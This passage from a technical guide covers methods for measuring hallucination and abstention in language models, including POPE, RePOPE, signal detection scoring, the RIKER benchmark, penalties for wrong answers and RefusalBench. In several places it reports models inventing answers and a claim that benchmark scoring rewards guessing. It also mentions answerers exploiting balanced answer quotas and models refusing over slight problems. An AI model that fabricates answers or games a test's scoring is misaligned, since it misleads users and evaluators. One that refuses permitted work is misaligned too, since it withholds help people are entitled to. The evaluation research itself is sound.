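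The Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE) replaced the captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of objects. Each photograph gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not.

Three ways of choosing the absent objects give three sets of 3,000 questions. The random set uses any of the 80 kinds of object except those in the photograph. The popular set uses the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection. The adversarial set uses the absent objects that most often appear with the ones in the photograph, such as a refrigerator for a picture of a kitchen. The questions about present objects are the same in all three sets.

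Differences between the sets therefore come almost entirely from the false questions. InstructBLIP, the best of the early models, had an accuracy of 88.7% on the random set and 74.4% on the adversarial set. It recognised about 94% of the present objects in the random set and 93% in the adversarial set. These figures mean that it correctly rejected about 84% of the absent objects in the random set but only 55% in the adversarial set.

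Three of the other models said "yes" to between 95% and 100% of the questions. MultiModal-GPT said "yes" every time in the popular and adversarial sets, and the balanced key duly gave it an accuracy of 50%. But Li and colleagues chose a different main score, F1. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of present objects that get a "yes":

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

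When half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. That score looks mediocre when it should look worthless, and it would rise to 0.89 if 80% of the correct answers were "yes". F1 ignores correct rejections, so it is a strange choice for testing whether models reject absent objects.

LLaVA's scores are weak evidence that POPE gives stable results when the question is reworded. Li and colleagues cited them as a sign of stability because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, on a scale of 100, across four wordings. But LLaVA said "yes" to nearly everything, and a model that does so scores about 66.7 with any wording.

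Later vision-language models often lean toward "yes" too. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports this lean in a wide variety of yes/no tasks. Further training can change it, and *VaPR* (2025) describes training after which LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL tended to say "no" more often instead.

#### A bias made by the scoring code

Some apparent leans toward "yes" or "no" come from how a program reads the answer. A language model's output is drawn from a fixed vocabulary in which "yes", "Yes" and "Yes" after a space are separate entries. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined code that compares the model's scores for only two entries, lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered all 9,000 questions with the capitalized forms after a space, so it never produced either of those entries.

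On the adversarial set, this code counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes". This raised the share of "yes" from 45% to 76% and lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers were the same. Jayakumar and Thilak looked at six papers that report improvements for this model on POPE. None of them explains how it read the answers, and five report a gain on the adversarial set smaller than this difference of 6.1 points. This doesn't show that any of the gains are false, since the papers may have used a sound method. Evaluators can guard against this error by comparing the share of "yes" answers with the share in the key, and should be suspicious of 76% when the key is half "yes".

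#### The corrected labels

POPE's answer key was balanced between "yes" and "no", but errors were more common among the "yes" answers. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people rechecked all 500 photographs. Of the questions recorded as "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous. For "no", the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. The original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

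Wrong "yes" labels reward models that answer "yes" too readily. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" 54% of the time, ranked first of 17 models by average F1 with the old labels and tenth with the new ones. InternVL2.5-78B, which answered "yes" 44% of the time, rose from twelfth to second. On the random set, the number of wrong "yes" answers almost doubled for most models under the new labels, because the old labels had counted many of these errors as correct.

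The errors also limit how high a good model can score. A model that read every image correctly would score only about 95% on the old random set, even if every ambiguous case were counted in its favor. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) lists an accuracy of 94.1% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on that set, which left little room to measure improvement. *SpecLook* (2026), which introduces a faster way of answering questions about images, reports that of 234 quick answers the old key marked as wrong, 137 were right according to the corrected labels, 41 were ambiguous, and 56 were real errors.

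The corrections left POPE unbalanced. In the random set, 2,774 questions remain and only about 42% of them have the answer "yes", so a program that always answers "no" would have an accuracy of about 58%. Neuhaus and Hein therefore urge care in interpreting accuracy on the new labels. Such a program would still have a balanced accuracy of 50%, so there is no need to discard good questions to restore equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

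### The costs of a quota

Equal shares are hardest to reach with short texts, such as the single news sentences that Zhang and colleagues used, because they contain few facts. A question writer that has to supply several true questions may ask whether the exercise began on Tuesday and then whether Tuesday was its first day. An answerer that gets one right will nearly always get the other right, so the second question adds little evidence. The same is true of near-misses about Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. A quota for "not provided" also requires the question writer to produce more of the questions it writes least reliably.

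An evaluator who wants one score for a model can balance the answers across the whole collection instead of within each text. A short text might then supply one question and a long report twelve. Balancing only the collection doesn't work for a metric that scores each summary separately, because the score expected from guessing would differ from one summary to the next.

A known quota also lets an answerer infer answers it couldn't find in the text. Multiple-choice exams have the same problem. In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) studied the SAT, the American college admission test, whose makers spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to E. The makers didn't publicize this, but it was visible in the answer keys of ten published tests. The correct answer never had the same position more than three times in a row, and it repeated the previous position 16% of the time instead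 of the 20% expected by chance.

Test takers can exploit a balanced answer key by answering the questions they know, then choosing the position they have used least for all the rest. If the key is perfectly balanced, someone who knows all the answers but one can deduce the last. In a simulation, someone who knew 90% of the answers guessed 33% of the others correctly, compared with 20% by chance. In short sections, they guessed 38% correctly. The strategy was worth 10 to 16 points on the verbal part of the SAT. Israel's testing institute stopped balancing its keys in 1999 because of this research.

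The effect on a test with false questions could be worse. Suppose an answerer sees nine questions together and knows that each answer occurs three times. It finds the three statements that the text confirms and the three that the text contradicts, then answers "not provided" for the rest. It scores 100% even if it would have made up answers to those last three questions when asked them separately, so the test would no longer measure abstention.

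The simplest precaution is to ask each question in a separate conversation and leave the quota out of the answerer's instructions. The evaluator can also choose the correct answers at random. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, consider this better than balancing because earlier answers then give no clue to later ones. If a language model writes the test, a program could randomly pick "yes", "no" or "not provided" for each question and prompt the model to write a question with that answer. The model would then not have to keep count, which GPT-4 failed to do for Zhang and colleagues.

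Drawing the answers at random works badly for very short tests. With nine questions, at least one of the three answers is missing about 8% of the time. With 300 questions, each answer will usually occur between 84 and 116 times, which is close enough to equal for most purposes.

People who build such tests for companies tend not to worry much about the proportions. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025), a guide for practitioners, recommends starting with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but says the exact proportion "isn't critical" and that diverse, difficult questions matter more. Calculation supports this for moderate differences. If a model does equally well on all three answers, changing the shares from equal thirds to 40%, 30% and 30% widens the margin of error for balanced accuracy by only about 1%, while changing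 them to 80%, 15% and 5% widens it by about 76%.

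## Scoring false questions separately from true ones

With a balanced answer key, a model can't score well by always responding the same way. But a single total score still combines how well the model can tell whether the source contains an answer with how readily it answers when in doubt. Long before language models, psychologists learned to separate the two by asking people about things that don't exist.

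### Invented laws and invented words

In 1947, the market researcher Sam Gill reported that 70% of respondents in an American survey had an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. The four possible replies were that it would be a good move for the United States, that the individual states should decide, that it was all right for foreign countries but not at home, and that it had no value. The survey didn't offer "don't know" as a reply. Gill didn't say in his article how many people took part. Two researchers who looked for records of the study in 1981 found none and treated it as an anecdote.

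Later studies are better documented, and their results are less dramatic. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policy issues that don't exist. This was more common among people who called themselves interested in politics and less common among those who knew more about it. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, gave respondents different versions of questions about three invented issues. They concluded that people answer largely because they feel pressured by the wording and by the way interviewers handle "don't know". How often people answer therefore depends on the question as well as the person, and the question also matters with language models.

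An invented law can show that someone claims too much, but not how much that person knows. In *The Over-Claiming Technique*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) measured both with a questionnaire of 150 names and terms from fields such as history, physics and popular culture. People rate their familiarity with each one from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). Three items in every group of 15 are invented, 30 in all.

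Some earlier researchers had scored only the invented items. Paulhus and colleagues objected that this wastes information, because people who exaggerate should do so about real items too. They calculated one score for accuracy (how well a person separates real items from invented ones) and another for readiness to claim familiarity. In a first trial with 44 students, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with an IQ test, and readiness to claim correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Both estimates are rough with so few students, but a larger study also found that over-claiming was independent of cognitive ability.

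Language teachers use made-up words in the same way. Meara's *Scoring a YES/NO vocabulary test* includes a list that mixes real words, such as "abdomen" and "etiolate", with made-up ones, such as "dicretule" and "potomite". Learners of English cross out the words they don't know. Under one of Meara's scoring formulas, a learner who claims to know 90% of the real words and 25% of the made-up ones has an estimated vocabulary of 585 words out of 1,000, while a simple count would give 900.

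Such a correction assumes that people guess on real words about as often as on invented ones. Zhang, Liu and Ai (2020), in *Pseudowords and guessing in the Yes/No format vocabulary test*, checked this with 105 students, using made-up words that matched the real ones in their lexical properties. Claims to know the made-up words correlated above 0.80 with guessing on the real ones. Stubbe and Stewart (2012) note, however, that research had found little evidence that the correction formulas work, which is a reason to publish the two rates and not just a corrected total.

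### Sensitivity and criterion

The two scores in the over-claiming questionnaire come from signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study people watching radar screens. An operator should report a submarine when there is one and stay silent when there isn't. Similarly, in a test with a source text, a model should give a specific answer when the text contains one and say "not provided" when it doesn't.

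The hit rate, $H$, is the share of answerable questions that get a specific answer. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of questions with no answer in the source that still get a specific answer, so it equals the fabrication rate. To keep the example simple, we assume for now that every specific answer to an answerable question is correct.

The theory pictures each question as producing some amount of evidence that the source contains the answer. The amounts vary, and they form two overlapping bell curves, one for questions with an answer and one for questions without. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a university tutorial, describes sensitivity, written $d'$, as the distance between the means of the two curves. The criterion, $c$, marks how much evidence the answerer needs before it gives a specific answer. Evaluators can calculate both from the two rates:

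$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, half of the area under the curve lies below 0 and 90% lies below 1.28, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.9) = 1.28$. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart has equal rates and a $d'$ of 0. A negative $c$ means the model leans toward answering, and a positive $c$ means it leans toward "not provided".

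Now take two models. Model A answers nearly everything, while model B is cautious.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Criterion, $c$ | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Accuracy when half the questions lack an answer | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy when 5% of the questions lack an answer | 89% | 71% |

The models get the same score on a balanced test. They are equally good at detecting whether the source has an answer and differ only in how they respond in uncertain cases.

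The last row shows why a tie on a balanced test may not hold in use. If a share $u$ of the questions lacks an answer, accuracy is

$$(1-u)H + u(1-F)$$

A company's policies answer most of the questions that customers ask about them. If only 5% of the questions lack an answer, model A is right 89% of the time and model B 71%. If 80% lack an answer, A drops to 74% and B rises to 86%. Balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of question equal weight, is 80% for both models in each case.

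Accuracy also gives all errors equal weight. If customers asked 1,000 questions, 50 of which had no answer in the policies, A would invent 15 answers and fail to answer 95 answerable questions. B would invent 5 answers and fail to answer 285 answerable questions. B invents ten fewer answers but gives 190 more unhelpful replies, so it is the better choice only if an invented answer does more than 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary "not provided". This could be true for drug doses but probably not for opening hours.

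#### Correcting a judge

When the model is a judge, a hit is a "yes" to a statement that the source supports, and a false alarm is a "yes" to one that it doesn't. Suppose the source supports 80% of the statements in a summary. A judge with A's rates accepts 90% of these and 30% of the others, so it gives the summary a score of 78%. A judge with B's rates gives the same summary 58%. If $s$ is the true share of supported statements, the judge's score is $F + (H-F)s$, and an evaluator who knows both rates can solve for $s$:

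$$s = \frac{\text{score} - F}{H - F}$$

This gives the true 80% for both judges. The correction requires a false-alarm rate, which can't be measured with true questions alone. It also assumes that the judge errs as often on the summary's statements as on the test questions.

#### How well the theory fits language models

Separating sensitivity from criterion is useful only if the two can change independently. *Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that they roughly can. It reports 72 comparisons in which researchers tried to shift a model's response bias. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, while the criterion moved wherever it had room to. An experiment with French-speaking learners of Dutch found something similar. A stricter instruction lowered the number of made-up words they claimed to know, but their scores agreed no better with their results on a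 translation task.

The criterion therefore depends on both the model and its prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals of unsafe requests and finds that the prompt mainly affects bias. An evaluator should measure a judge's two rates with the prompt the judge will use later.

A new version of a model can also have a different criterion without being more discerning. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents decline tasks that they shouldn't carry out. From one generation of DeepSeek models to the next, sensitivity rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Abstaining counts as the hit in this test, so a higher criterion means a stronger lean toward acting. Over-claiming research also reverses the sign, as *A Brief Guide to Scoring an Overclaiming Questionnaire* points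 out, so readers have to check the direction of $c$ before comparing studies.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models in 168,000 trials and found unequal widths for all three. With unequal widths, $d'$ depends partly on the criterion, so a small difference in $d'$ between a bold model and a cautious one may reflect only their different criteria. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a false alarm and one question to the counts, which turns 0 out of 11 into 0.5 out of 12.

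### RIKER

Roig's benchmark RIKER scores false questions separately from true ones in tests on long documents. Roig generates the documents from a database with fixed templates, so no language model writes any of them. The documents are connected, so a sales agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation. A program grades the answers against the database, so no model has to act as judge.

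About half the questions ask for a fact from one document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Another 40% require combining several documents, for example to count a landlord's leases. The remaining 10% are false questions about people or clauses that don't appear in the documents. The absent people's names come from the same pool as the names in the documents, so they work like the matched made-up words in the vocabulary test.

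Roig calls accuracy on the single-document questions "grounding" and reports it separately from the fabrication rate on the false questions. Questions that combine documents count toward neither score, because a wrong total may come from an arithmetic mistake.

Roig also reports a pooled score, "faithfulness", which can be the same for models with very different fabrication rates. On the smallest set of documents, Qwen3-Next 80B and Qwen3-Coder 480B both have a faithfulness of 86.0%, but Qwen3-Next has 91.4% grounding and 40.9% fabrication, while Qwen3-Coder has 84.5% grounding and 6.8% fabrication. They are a real example of models A and B. Qwen3-Next came third of 33 models in overall accuracy despite its fabrication rate, because only one question in ten was false.

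Roig gave ten models four sets of questions, each with 150 true and 150 false ones, and ran every set eight times. The table adds $d'$ and $c$ for six of the models, calculated from each model's two reported rates.

| Model | Grounding | Fabrication | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% | 3.87 | +0.10 |
| GLM-4.6 | 93.8% | 9.7% | 2.84 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% | 2.60 | −0.36 |
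| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.4% | 19.9% | 2.21 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.3% | 38.8% | 1.38 | −0.40 |
| Granite 4 Small | 67.5% | 54.5% | 0.34 | −0.28 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 finds facts almost as reliably as GLM-4.5 but makes up answers eight times as often. Roig concludes that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are distinct abilities. The calculated values suggest that DeepSeek both answers more readily and is less able to tell when the answer is missing. If a stricter prompt changed only how readily it answers, reducing fabrication to 2.1% would also lower its grounding to about 71%.

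These values of $d'$ and $c$ are approximate, because the grounding score can be lower than the hit rate. A model that gives the wrong rent for a lease has given a specific answer, but Roig scores that answer as a failure, just like "unknown". The true hit rates are therefore at least as high as the grounding scores, and the models lean toward answering at least as much as the table suggests. To calculate $c$ properly, an evaluator would need to know how often a model replies "unknown" to answerable questions, which Roig doesn't report.

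### Eleven false questions

Qwen3-Next's 40.9% fabrication rate came from a test of 110 questions, about 11 of them false. In other RIKER tests, with about 30, 50 and 600 false questions, the same model's rate was 9.6%, 15.2% and 19.9% respectively. Roig attributes the high figure to the small number of questions, and the arithmetic supports this, since each of 11 false questions accounts for about 9 percentage points of the rate.

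Roig ran the small test eight times, and the rate comes from 36 fabrications in 88 replies. If the replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 51% and exclude all the later figures. But a model that makes up a rent for an absent landlord once will often do so again when it gets the same question. In the worst case, the repeats add no information about other questions, and the interval for 11 questions runs from about 18% to 68%, which includes the 19.9% from the largest test. Repeats help measure how much a model's replies vary, but testing whether the result holds for other questions requires new ones.

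A perfect result on 11 questions is also weak evidence. In the small test, GLM-4.5 fabricated nothing, which Roig calls perfect hallucination resistance. A model that makes up answers 20% of the time would still answer 11 independent questions without fabricating about once in 12 attempts. With 150 questions, a perfect score would rule out any rate above about 2%.

Estimating a fabrication rate near 10% to within 5 points takes about 140 false questions, and estimating it to within 3 points takes about 380. Distinguishing a model with a 10% rate from one with a 20% rate takes about 200 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even with 150 questions per set, Qwen3-235B's rate in Roig's larger test ranged from 11.2% to 18.5% across the four sets.

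Vocabulary tests that include made-up words have the same problem. Meara normally uses 25 made-up words alongside 50 real ones, so a single false alarm, where someone claims to know a made-up word, moves the false-alarm rate by four percentage points. Meara also found that false alarms nearly always involve the same few made-up words. If the same is true of false questions, the rate on a short list may be high or low depending on whether the list happens to include a question that often causes false alarms.

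### Longer documents and higher temperatures

A later and larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026), tested 35 models on documents of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The reported percentages for the shortest documents are consistent with a set of 126 false questions, each asked eight times. GLM 4.5 again had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%, and the median was about 25%.

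Fabrication usually increased with document length. The lowest rate for any model was 3.19% at 128,000 tokens and 10.25% at 200,000, although only 11 models could take the longest documents and GLM 4.5 was not among them. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0% to 13.8% and then to 69.5%. Its grounding at the longest length was only 57.9%, probably because it answered most questions of both kinds and got many of the true ones wrong. These rates would give it a negative $d'$, which would normally mean that it answered more readily when the answer was missing. A good result on short documents therefore doesn't show that a model will do well on long ones.

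Roig also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Many developers set it to zero to prevent fabrication. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, fabrication was lowest at zero in 42 cases and at one of the three higher settings in 48. Roig takes this as evidence that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. But this compares one temperature with the best of three. If temperature made no difference, fabrication would be lowest at zero in only about 22 or 23 of the 90 cases. The actual count was nearly twice that, which favours zero over any other single setting.

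At temperature zero, however, models get stuck repeating themselves more often. On documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its replies at zero and in 2% at the highest setting. Evaluators need a rule for these endless replies, because they are neither abstentions nor useful answers.

The software that runs a model may affect how often it fabricates answers more than temperature does. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 6.35% of its answers on one group of servers and 14.38% on another, with the same questions and temperature. Roig suspects that the servers had different versions of vLLM, the software that ran the models.

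Fabrication rates also differed widely between the two studies. On documents of the shortest length, Qwen3-Next's rate fell from 40.9% in the first study to 7.0% in the second. The first study's larger test gave 19.9%. Roig describes that test's documents as the 128,000-token collection, but the token counts fit the shorter one. The gap between 19.9% and 7.0% is too wide for chance alone. New questions, new documents and different software could all have contributed, as could Roig's choice to report each model's results at its best temperature and hardware. It is therefore safest to compare models' fabrication rates within one test.

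#### A gap that measures boldness

The follow-up calculates the gap between grounding and fabrication by adding the two percentages and subtracting 100. Llama 3.1 70B has 90.2% grounding and 49.5% fabrication, for a gap of +39.7. GLM 4.5 Air has 91.5% and 3.4%, for a gap of −5.2. Roig interprets a large gap as a sign that a model lacks a separate, trained ability to resist fabrication.

The gap is zero exactly when $c$ is zero and positive whenever $c$ is negative, so it measures a bias toward answering, which a different prompt might change. A model can have a large gap and still be good at telling when the answer is missing. In this example, however, the two models also differ in sensitivity, with a $d'$ of about 1.3 for Llama and 3.2 for GLM, so greater caution alone would not make Llama as reliable as GLM.

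#### Who ran the tests, and when

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which offers AI software to businesses, and so has a commercial interest in showing that businesses need to test how models handle their documents. Signal65 supplied the servers. Neither company owns any of the tested models. Roig has promised to release the documents, questions and replies, which would let others check the results.

Roig ran the tests around Christmas 2025, only on models whose weights are public, and did not test GPT, Claude or Gemini. A year later, the rates are more useful for showing how the method behaves than for choosing a model.

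### Credit for abstention

Most tests of language models give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that did, and it gave partial credit. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess can only help, however unlikely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models keep making things up partly because developers optimize them for such tests. They published a later version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

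OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions asked without a source text. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, because it almost never abstained. Its accuracy was two points higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

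Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold, $t$. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and at 90% it is nine. With a one-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, though neither model knew of such a rule when it answered.

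False questions change this calculation, because "not provided" can be the correct answer. Even without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing improves the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be correct than "not provided". Suppose a model knows how often each answer is correct on a yes/no test but has no idea about a particular question. If 5% of the questions lack an answer and the rest divide evenly between "yes" and "no", a guess of "yes" is right 47.5% of the time and "not provided" 5% of the time. If each of the three answers is correct a third of the time, guessing gains nothing. A test with enough false questions therefore rewards abstention, but a handful among hundreds of true ones hardly does.

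A penalty is still useful because it separates an unnecessary "not provided" from an invented answer, both of which otherwise score zero. An evaluator could give one point for each correct reply, zero for "not provided" when the source has the answer, and $-k$ for a wrong specific answer. "Not provided" counts as correct when the source lacks the answer. On a balanced test, where models A and B tie on accuracy, any penalty puts B ahead. With 5% false questions, A stays ahead until $k$ exceeds 18. "I don't know" needs separate treatment because it expresses uncertainty without claiming that the source lacks the answer.

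Stating the penalty in the prompt also makes it possible to compare a model's accuracy and errors at several thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. A model that follows the instruction should abstain more as the threshold rises, so its hit and false-alarm rates should both fall. Comparing these rates across thresholds shows how many correct answers the model loses for each fabrication it avoids, and doesn't require assuming that the two bell curves are equally wide.

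## False questions that are too easy

A model with high sensitivity can separate the true questions in a test from the false ones, but it may do so by a shortcut. If every false question contains an invented name, a short program can separate them perfectly by searching the source for each name in the question. It prints "yes" if it finds them all and "not provided" if any is missing.

An evaluator might ask whether Colonel Varn, an invented person, commanded the military exercise described in a news item. A program that only checks whether the name appears in the item won't find "Varn" and will correctly answer "no". It will also get every other question with an invented name right, because evaluators choose these names so that they don't occur in the source. True questions use names from the source, so the program answers "yes" to those. It scores 100% on both kinds, even if there are equal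 numbers of each.

Near-miss questions have the same weakness if the altered detail is a new word. GPT-4's ten questions about the exercise, from the study by Zhang and colleagues, are an example. Suppose the program counts weekdays as names and prints "no", as that answer key requires, when a name in the question is missing from the item. It gets the five true questions right, and also the false ones about France and Wednesday, which the item doesn't mention. It fails only on the three false questions whose names all appear in the item, such as whether the exercise involves only the United States and Albania. It scores seven out of ten, two more than a program that always prints "yes".

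A careful reader might start by searching for a name, and a model that does so has at least consulted the source. But the result doesn't show whether the model would notice a missing fact about someone the source does mention.

### Unfamiliar names

A model may not even need to search the article. Suppose an article about a summit mentions Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron, while the false questions are about people called Orrin Tavesk and Lume Hadrick. A model could get every question right by answering "yes" about names it recognised and "not provided" about the rest.

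For this to work, the model must have an internal signal of whether a name is familiar. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have found such signals. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some patterns were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. An unknown-name pattern was also active for "Michael Joordan" and for a film called "20 Angry Men".

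These patterns affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the unknown-name pattern, the smaller Gemma 2 model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name pattern could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

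Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a signal for known names suppresses this default. It therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers switched on this signal for Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess.

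The signal can also be active when the model knows the name but not the answer. In an example from the technical account in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes such research, the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and named a famous paper by other people. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. If this is typical, a false question about a familiar name is harder than one about an invented name, because the familiar name makes the model less likely to abstain. The account also reports that switching on the unknown-name signal wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be strong to have an effect. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

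#### Unknown is not the same as invented

Ferrando and colleagues took their unknown names from a database of real things, so their results concern familiarity, not existence. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared the two directly in four Polish models, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four fields. It measured how concentrated a model's internal activity was just before it answered. The table gives the results for athletes as AUROC, the probability that a measurement ranks a random name from one group above a random name from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

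| Groups compared | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 |
| famous and obscure but real | 0.97–1.00 |
| obscure but real and invented | 0.70–0.82 |

Replacing Orrin Tavesk with a real but little-known diplomat would leave the clue in the summit test, because an obscure real name stands out from famous ones as clearly as an invented name does.

A model can have a familiarity signal without acting on it. In 2,520 answers about athletes, the Polish models declined twice and hedged once. In a follow-up with twelve models from four families, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found that only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without intervention. Changing the familiarity signal in that model raised its refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100% and lowered the rate for unknown names from 73% to zero.

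Some of these results could come from other differences between the questions, such as phrasing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) ruled this out by changing only the name. One pair asks who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist. In Qwen3-4B, the two kinds of question produced different internal activity, most clearly in layer 23 of 36. There the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the difference between two groups with the variation inside each, reached 1.15. Harmful and harmless requests were separated more clearly, with a ratio of 2.65. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, and they didn't match the real and invented names for fame.

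None of these experiments gave the models a source text. They show that a model can have the information it needs to reject an invented name before it reads anything, and that in some models this information affects whether they decline to answer. They don't show that a model given the article relies on this clue instead of reading. That possibility is plausible enough to justify removing the clue, which takes little effort.

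### What happens with harder questions

The best-known early comparison of easy and hard false questions comes from SQuAD 2.0, the collection of unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues published in 2018. They asked people to write questions that were on a paragraph's topic and had a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the 1937 treaty was called, and a program that looks for the name of a law will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

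Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested three reading programs on these questions, then did the same with two kinds of automatically generated questions. The scores are F1 scores for the best of the three programs. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, with full credit for abstaining when there is no answer.

| How the unanswerable questions came about | Best F1 |
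|---|---|
| people wrote them to look answerable | 67.6 |
| a program paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article | 83.0 |
| a program replaced names and numbers with similar ones, or words with their opposites | 89.6 |

The questions with replaced names and numbers were the easiest, even though they are near-misses. The reading programs had trained on questions altered in the same way, so they could learn to recognize the alterations. A current model usually hasn't trained on an evaluator's questions, so the gap between its scores on automatic and human-written questions could be smaller. The scores also include ordinary answerable questions. Still, an evaluator who used only the automatic questions would have rated the best program 15 to 22 points higher than one who used the human-written questions. About half of the programs' wrong answers to the unanswerable questions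 were the plausible answer the writer had in mind.

#### RefusalBench

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, varied the difficulty more systematically. They started with questions that leading models could answer from the accompanying text, then had language models damage the question or the text according to 176 written instructions. The instructions cover six kinds of problem:

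- an ambiguous question or text
- contradictory facts
- missing information
- a false assumption in the question
- a mismatch in detail, such as asking for a city's average income when the text gives two people's salaries
- a request for an opinion or prediction that facts can't settle

Each kind has three levels of intensity. At the lowest level, the problem is slight and the model should still answer. At the other two, it should refuse and choose the right reason from a list. The lowest level catches models that refuse over slight problems, so it serves the same purpose as true questions in a yes/no test.

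Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models. On 1,600 questions with a single document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time. On 1,506 questions with several documents, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These models are more than a year old, so the differences between kinds of question now matter more than the rates themselves.

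Models recognised missing information fairly reliably, but Muhamed and colleagues call mismatches in detail nearly unsolvable. A test with only missing information would have made the models look much better at handling a faulty source. Part of their success may also come from overusing the "missing information" label, since a model that gives this label for most problems will be right whenever information is missing. On the single-document questions, the models chose it for about a quarter of all their replies, and often used it for ambiguity and mismatched detail.

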